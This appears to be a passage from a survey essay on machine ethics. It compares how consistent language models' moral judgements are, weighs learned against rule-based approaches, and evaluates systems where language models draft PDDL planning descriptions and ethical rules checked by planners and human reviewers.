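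The last column shows each model's worst result among 15 combinations of job and stakes, so the typical change was smaller. The measure of decisiveness is also flawed because it averages over the five wordings first. An agent that always acts under three wordings and never under the other two averages 60% and scores only 0.04, although it always makes the same choice under any given wording. Some of the reported indecision may therefore be instability between wordings, counted twice. Libert and colleagues warn that training models to raise the score could make them rigid.

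They conclude that alignment cannot yet meaningfully apply to such agents. Three scripted dilemmas with no agreed answer are too little evidence for that conclusion, and companies have since released newer models. In another of their experiments, agents could commit insider trading. Claude 4 Sonnet, GPT-5 and GPT-OSS 120B refused at every level of randomness, in 300 runs at each level. This suggests that models may be steadier when one option is clearly wrong, although the experiment did not vary the wording.

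Models also seem steadier when they only give an opinion. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), models from five families judged ten pairs of reworded scenarios, and each gave the same verdict on both versions in nine or ten pairs. They included Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model with the 99-point change. Ten pairs are too few for a precise estimate, but the contrast is a reason not to infer how an agent will act from its answers to a questionnaire.

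Larger tests show that some kinds of rewording change models' verdicts more than others. For *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) collected 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and had four older models judge the original posts and altered versions. Small edits, such as changing the weather, flipped 7.5% of the verdicts, which is within the range of how often the models contradicted themselves on unchanged posts. Retelling the story from a different point of view flipped 24.3%. The researchers also varied whether the models explained before judging and where their instructions appeared, and verdicts agreed across these setups only about two thirds of the time.

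Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (*Incoherent by Design?*, 2026) tested whether models stay consistent within one school of ethics. They gave three small open models several versions of the same dilemma, translated the answers into logical formulas and looked for contradictions. In the worst case, 78% of the comparisons contained a contradiction. But the moral emphasis also varied slightly between versions, so some of the differences between answers may have been justified.

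Consistency alone does not make a judgement good. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), a model was trained on moral arguments that it scored itself. After training, reversing the order of the options flipped 6.6% of its verdicts on hard cases, down from 14.3%. But when the same conflict was told from each side in turn, the model still agreed with whoever was telling the story 44.0% of the time, compared with 45.3% before. Without this training, putting four well-chosen examples in the model's prompt reduced that figure to 26.8%.

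A plan-judging program always returns the same verdict on the same description, which is an advantage. Rewording the description can still change the verdict. For example, a modeller who separates the heavy man's fall from his death can reverse the program's verdict on whether the plan uses harm as a means. With the program, though, a reader can find the line in the description that caused the change.

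### The case for learning and the case against

Jiang and colleagues favour learning from examples because abstract rules are hard to apply when they conflict, as when someone lies to protect a loved one's feelings, and because hand-written logic has proved brittle in varied real-world situations. Learning from many people's judgements also reduces the influence of the researchers' own values.

The first reason is strong, because Delphi or a language model can respond to a sentence about a situation nobody anticipated, whereas a planning program first needs a full description of the situation. The second is weaker, because researchers still choose the sources, the people and the corrections. Jiang and colleagues accept that a purely learned model inherits its sources' prejudices. They cite the philosopher John Rawls, who first proposed looking for patterns in people's judgements and later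 argued that principles of justice must also correct those judgements. Vishwanath and Slavkovik report that critics object that Jiang and colleagues invoke Rawls but leave out what justice requires.

Another objection concerns the reasons models give. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research in which people rated models' moral advice at least as highly as that of professional ethicists. It also cites findings that models' abstract principles do not match their concrete judgements, and that their justifications change depending on who seems to be asking. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva warn that an explanation may rationalise a verdict rather than cause it. By contrast, a necessary reason extracted from the formula of a test determines the verdict. Dargasz's agent comes close to this because its listed reasons determine which duty it follows, but they do not explain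 the movements of its networks.

Defenders of learning can answer that researchers have mostly tried explicit tests on small invented cases, such as trolleys, puzzle games and the stolen insulin. Exact reasons are less useful if the method works only where someone has already simplified the world. This criticism is fair, but it also applies to much of the work on learning. Dargasz's first map was seven squares by seven, and Vishwanath and Slavkovik describe several of the reinforcement-learning experiments as toy problems. Delphi and the large language models do deal with ordinary life, but their evaluations mostly measure agreement with people, who can agree on a mistake, or with the models' own other answers.

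The approaches also differ in how much has to be changed to correct a mistake. A critic can change one number in a planning task, and an ethicist can add one case to GenEth. Delphi needed about 200,000 corrected answers to roughly halve its errors on the rights test, and some groups still fared worse than others. But those corrections improved its answers about many groups and rights at once, while the changed number affects only the task in which it appears.

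## Letting language models write the description and the rules

One way to combine learning with an explicit test is to have a language model draft the formal description and rules that a plan-judging program needs. A person corrects the draft, and the program uses it to judge the plan.

### From a principle to a plan

Tammy Zhong, Yang Song and Maurice Pagnucco of the University of New South Wales presented *Principles2Plan*, a prototype of this kind, in December 2025. Its language model drafts rules for each situation, because one principle can require different things in different situations. For example, concern for a passenger's welfare may justify an unauthorised shortcut if the passenger urgently needs a doctor, but not on a leisure trip.

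Suppose a care robot has to bring Mrs Lee her tablets while she is sitting in the lounge with visitors. The process has six steps:

1. The user uploads two files in PDDL, the standard language for planning tasks. One defines the actions, and the other lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal. The user also describes the situation in words, names a principle such as privacy and picks a language model.
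2. The model proposes rules in English, with a reason for each. One rule might be that naming a resident's medicine in front of visitors is a disclosure. The model attaches "ethical features" to each rule, and disclosure would be a negative one.
3. The user adds, deletes or rewrites rules and gives each feature a weight from 1 to 5.
4. The model translates the rules into PDDL-Ethical, an extension of PDDL, and the user checks the code against the English rules.
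5. A program turns the code into ordinary PDDL with action costs, using Jedwabny's translation. The planner Fast Downward then searches for a plan.
6. The user sees this plan next to the one that the planner produces from the original files.

Without the rules, the robot might announce Mrs Lee's tablets in the lounge, whereas with them it might first invite her to her room. In this system the model writes the rules, but a person still has to write the planning files. The planner can find the second plan only if those files include an action for inviting her and a fact about who is present.

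### Costs do not give a verdict

*Principles2Plan* doesn't test whether a plan is permissible. The costs steer the planner away from breaking rules but don't prevent it. Suppose the user enters the footbridge case, makes the survival of the five people the goal, and gives a rule against pushing people the maximum weight of 5. Every plan that saves the five includes the push, so the planner returns a plan that includes it. It would return the same plan if the rule were removed, and a user who compares the two could easily conclude that the push complies with the rule.

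The deontological test would reject that plan if the modeller had marked pushing as bad. A developer could add such a test after the search, so that the program warns the user when even the best-scoring plan is impermissible. The weights alone are not enough to produce this warning, because they rank breaches against each other but don't establish which ones no benefit can justify. *Formalisation and Evaluation of Properties for Consequentialist Machine Ethics*, a separate paper from the same research group, expresses several principles in the situation calculus, a logic for describing how actions change the world, to verify whether a plan is permissible.

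### What the evaluation measured

Zhong, Song and Pagnucco tested the underlying method in *Generation of Ethical Rules Using Large Language Models*, on nine scenarios from three domains. They used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, an open-weight model from 2025. The rules it wrote had an average similarity of 0.82 to reference rules, and the model produced working code in 82.2% of cases, with minimal manual edits.

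The similarity score comes from Sentence-BERT, a model that converts sentences into lists of numbers. It measures how close two sentences are, but a small difference in wording can matter a great deal morally. For example, "Do not share a resident's health information with anyone" is very close to "Do not share a resident's health information with anyone outside the care team", but a robot that followed the first rule would not tell a nurse that a resident had collapsed. The code figure has a similar limit, since code can run and still express the wrong rule. Neither figure measures whether users catch such mistakes or whether the final plans are better. Zhong, Song and Pagnucco call the results "not exceptional" but promising.

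Later work adds a check on the reasoning behind moral rules. In *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026), language models translate 103 short arguments into formal logic, and a theorem prover checks whether each conclusion follows. In one argument, a patient severely confused by fever refuses a simple, life-saving treatment. The explanation is that the refusal does not express an autonomous decision, so the reason to treat remains. If a proof fails, the prover reports the failed step and the model revises its explanation, up to three times.

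The choice of logic made a large difference. The best combination, GPT-4o with KD, reached a valid explanation for 77.67% of the arguments. KD is a logic of obligation in which anything obligatory is also permitted. First-order logic, the usual general-purpose choice, has no such built-in principle, and it led to fewer syntax errors but also fewer valid explanations. A valid proof is still limited evidence, because a model can repair a failed proof by adding a false premise.

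### Models that write the planning files

To remove the remaining manual work, a language model would have to write the planning files too. In 2024, models were bad at this. On the benchmark *Planetarium* (2024), 94.4% of GPT-4o's descriptions appeared valid, but only 24.8% were correct.

Newer systems do much better. Laule, Hauswirth and colleagues (2026), in *PDDLCoder*, built an agent that writes both files from plain language. The agent can run a syntax checker and a planner on its drafts, and a second model call looks for steps in the resulting plan that conflict with the original text. Laule and colleagues then ran the finished plans in a simulation that the agent had never seen. Results on the 106 test problems depended heavily on the language model:

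| Model | Invalid code | Valid code, no plan | Plan fails in the simulation | Plan works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0 | 2 | 9 | 95 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8 | 2 | 31 | 65 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 26 | 3 | 21 | 56 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99 | 3 | 4 | 0 |

The best result was 89.6%, compared with at most 45.3% for adapted versions of earlier methods that write planning files. Without the second model call, the number of working plans fell from 95 to 73. In one domain, for instance, where a robot moves rings between pegs, the generated files often allowed it to move a ring that lay underneath another.

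The simulation catches that mistake because the robot's move fails. But it can miss a forgotten side effect, because it checks only whether each action is possible and whether the final state satisfies the goal. Side effects may be the most important part of the description for a moral test.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) compared the descriptions themselves. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, each described nine small games three times. Of the 135 descriptions, 134 passed a strict mechanical check, but only 28 exactly matched the structure of the reference. The models mostly added things that were not in the reference. In one game, Claude Opus 5 invented bids that the case explicitly excluded, and its description grew to 101 states.

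In open-ended situations involving, for example, scarce resources or unequal stakeholders, four of the five models covered only 21% to 38% of the expected structure. Claude Opus 5 covered 72%, but less than half of what it wrote matched the reference. These scores are rough, because two reasonable descriptions can differ in detail, and Djaffal and colleagues had not yet asked people to judge which differences matter.

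They also found that naming the country in a scenario changed the structure of most models' descriptions. Llama 3.3, for example, described one scenario with 8 states when it was set in India and 16 when it was set in the United States. They ran each version only once, so chance may explain some of this. If the effect is real, changing only the country's name could change the moral verdict on a plan.

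### Leaving the planning to the model as well

Language models can find plans themselves, which raises the question of why one should write files for a planner instead. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) gave models the PDDL files for 360 new tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best classical planner solved 234. Gemini still solved 231 when random strings replaced all the meaningful names. It needed far more computing power than the planner.

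Corrêa and colleagues still relied on a validator, a program that checks every step of a plan against the description. A moral test also needs the description. So a language model can replace the planner, but the formal description is still necessary.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) used hidden PDDL files to check models that saw only plain-language tasks. The best setup solved 78% of the solvable tasks when it wrote a complete plan, and 40% when the model acted step by step. Most failures came from actions whose preconditions did not hold. When acting step by step, the models checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. Adding a second model call as a critic hardly changed how often they attempted an impossible action.

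Ten of the 50 tasks had no solution, and the models recognised this in only 32 of 360 attempts. That weakness would matter in moral planning, where sometimes the right answer is that no permissible plan exists. But Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues deliberately used older models without special training in reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, so current models may do much better. They recommend that a validator block impossible actions before the agent carries them out, and this advice does not depend on the model.

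An agent may also depart from a plan that passed the moral test. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had agents declare a plan and then act with the plan in their prompt. On three of four benchmarks, the agents carried out the declared steps in order in only 12% to 45% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Agents were generally less likely to follow longer plans. A program that makes the agent follow the declared structure reduces this problem. Without such a program, the moral test has to be run again whenever the agent departs from its plan.

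### A missing effect hides a harm

If a language model describes the switch case but leaves out the effect that kills the man on the side track, everyone survives in its description. Pulling the switch then passes even the Asimovian test, which it fails when the description is complete.

The usual checks can miss the omission. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, check generated files with a parser, a program that compares them with the domain's vocabulary, a planner, a validator and a language model that acts as critic. In the switch example, the code is valid, the planner finds the plan of pulling the switch, and the validator confirms that the five survive. Only the critic compares the file with the original story, and it may miss the omission too. Rosa and colleagues found that generated files can pass all these checks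 and still differ from the reference, including in extra runs with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7.

A test with a known outcome can reveal an effect missing from the description. *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models* (Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher, 2026) uses plans that must reach a goal and plans that must fail at a particular step. A reviewer can check for a missing harm by making that harm the goal of a test. In the switch case, the test would require that pulling the lever end with the one man dead. If the description omits his death, the program runs the pull and reports an error because he is still alive.

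Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher also asked language models to repair descriptions of 12 planning domains with deliberately inserted errors. The best model scored 0.87 on a measure that combines how many of its repairs were right and how many of the errors it found, compared with 0.49 for an older symbolic method. But the model's repaired descriptions passed only 82% of the tests on average, while the symbolic method's pass all of them by design. A language model can therefore suggest repairs, but a program should run the tests afterwards.

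The tests can catch a harm only if somebody thinks of it. The reviewer should write them from the original story before reading the generated file, since the file may distract the reviewer from what it omits. If the file has no variable for the man, the test cannot run, which is also a useful warning. Comparing descriptions from several models may expose further gaps, although models can leave out the same thing.

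### A plausible rule misreads the principle

The rule against sharing health information with anyone sounds like a privacy rule, so a user who skims a list of proposed rules may well accept it. Lowering its weight would make the robot more likely to alert the nurse, but also more likely to share health information with visitors, so the user has to rewrite the rule.

A theorem prover would not find this mistake, because the conclusion that the robot must not tell the nurse follows from the rule. The model's explanation may not help, since it can make a bad rule sound sensible. A better check is to test the rule on pairs of cases that differ in one morally important respect and whose answers people agree on. Here the robot should tell a nurse about the collapse but should not tell a visitor about a resident's medication. The faulty rule gives the wrong answer for the nurse. People who know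 the setting should choose the cases, because a model that misunderstands privacy may write cases with the same mistake.

### The reviewer cannot read the code

*Principles2Plan* relies on the user to compare the rules with the PDDL-Ethical code, but Zhong, Song and Pagnucco acknowledge that the intended users, such as experts in care or rescue work, are unlikely to know PDDL.

Plain-language translations may not solve this. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested how well 62 people could judge whether formal rules for a robot team guaranteed that it would win a simple game of capture the flag. On average they chose the right answer 45% of the time, compared with about a third for guessing among the three options. They tended to approve faulty rules, and were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Rewriting the formulas in English or drawing them as decision trees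 made no significant difference. People familiar with formal methods did somewhat better but also tended to be overconfident. The game is far from a moral decision, and trained reviewers might do better with short rules, since these participants had only brief instruction.

A developer can measure how well reviewers catch errors by planting some in a few of the files, such as a deleted effect, a reversed condition or two swapped weights, and counting how many the reviewers find. If reviewers approve most of the damaged files, their approval of the others is weak evidence that those are correct. The developer can then ask them to judge the plans that the code produces in familiar cases. A carer who knows no PDDL can still judge whether the robot should have told the nurse.
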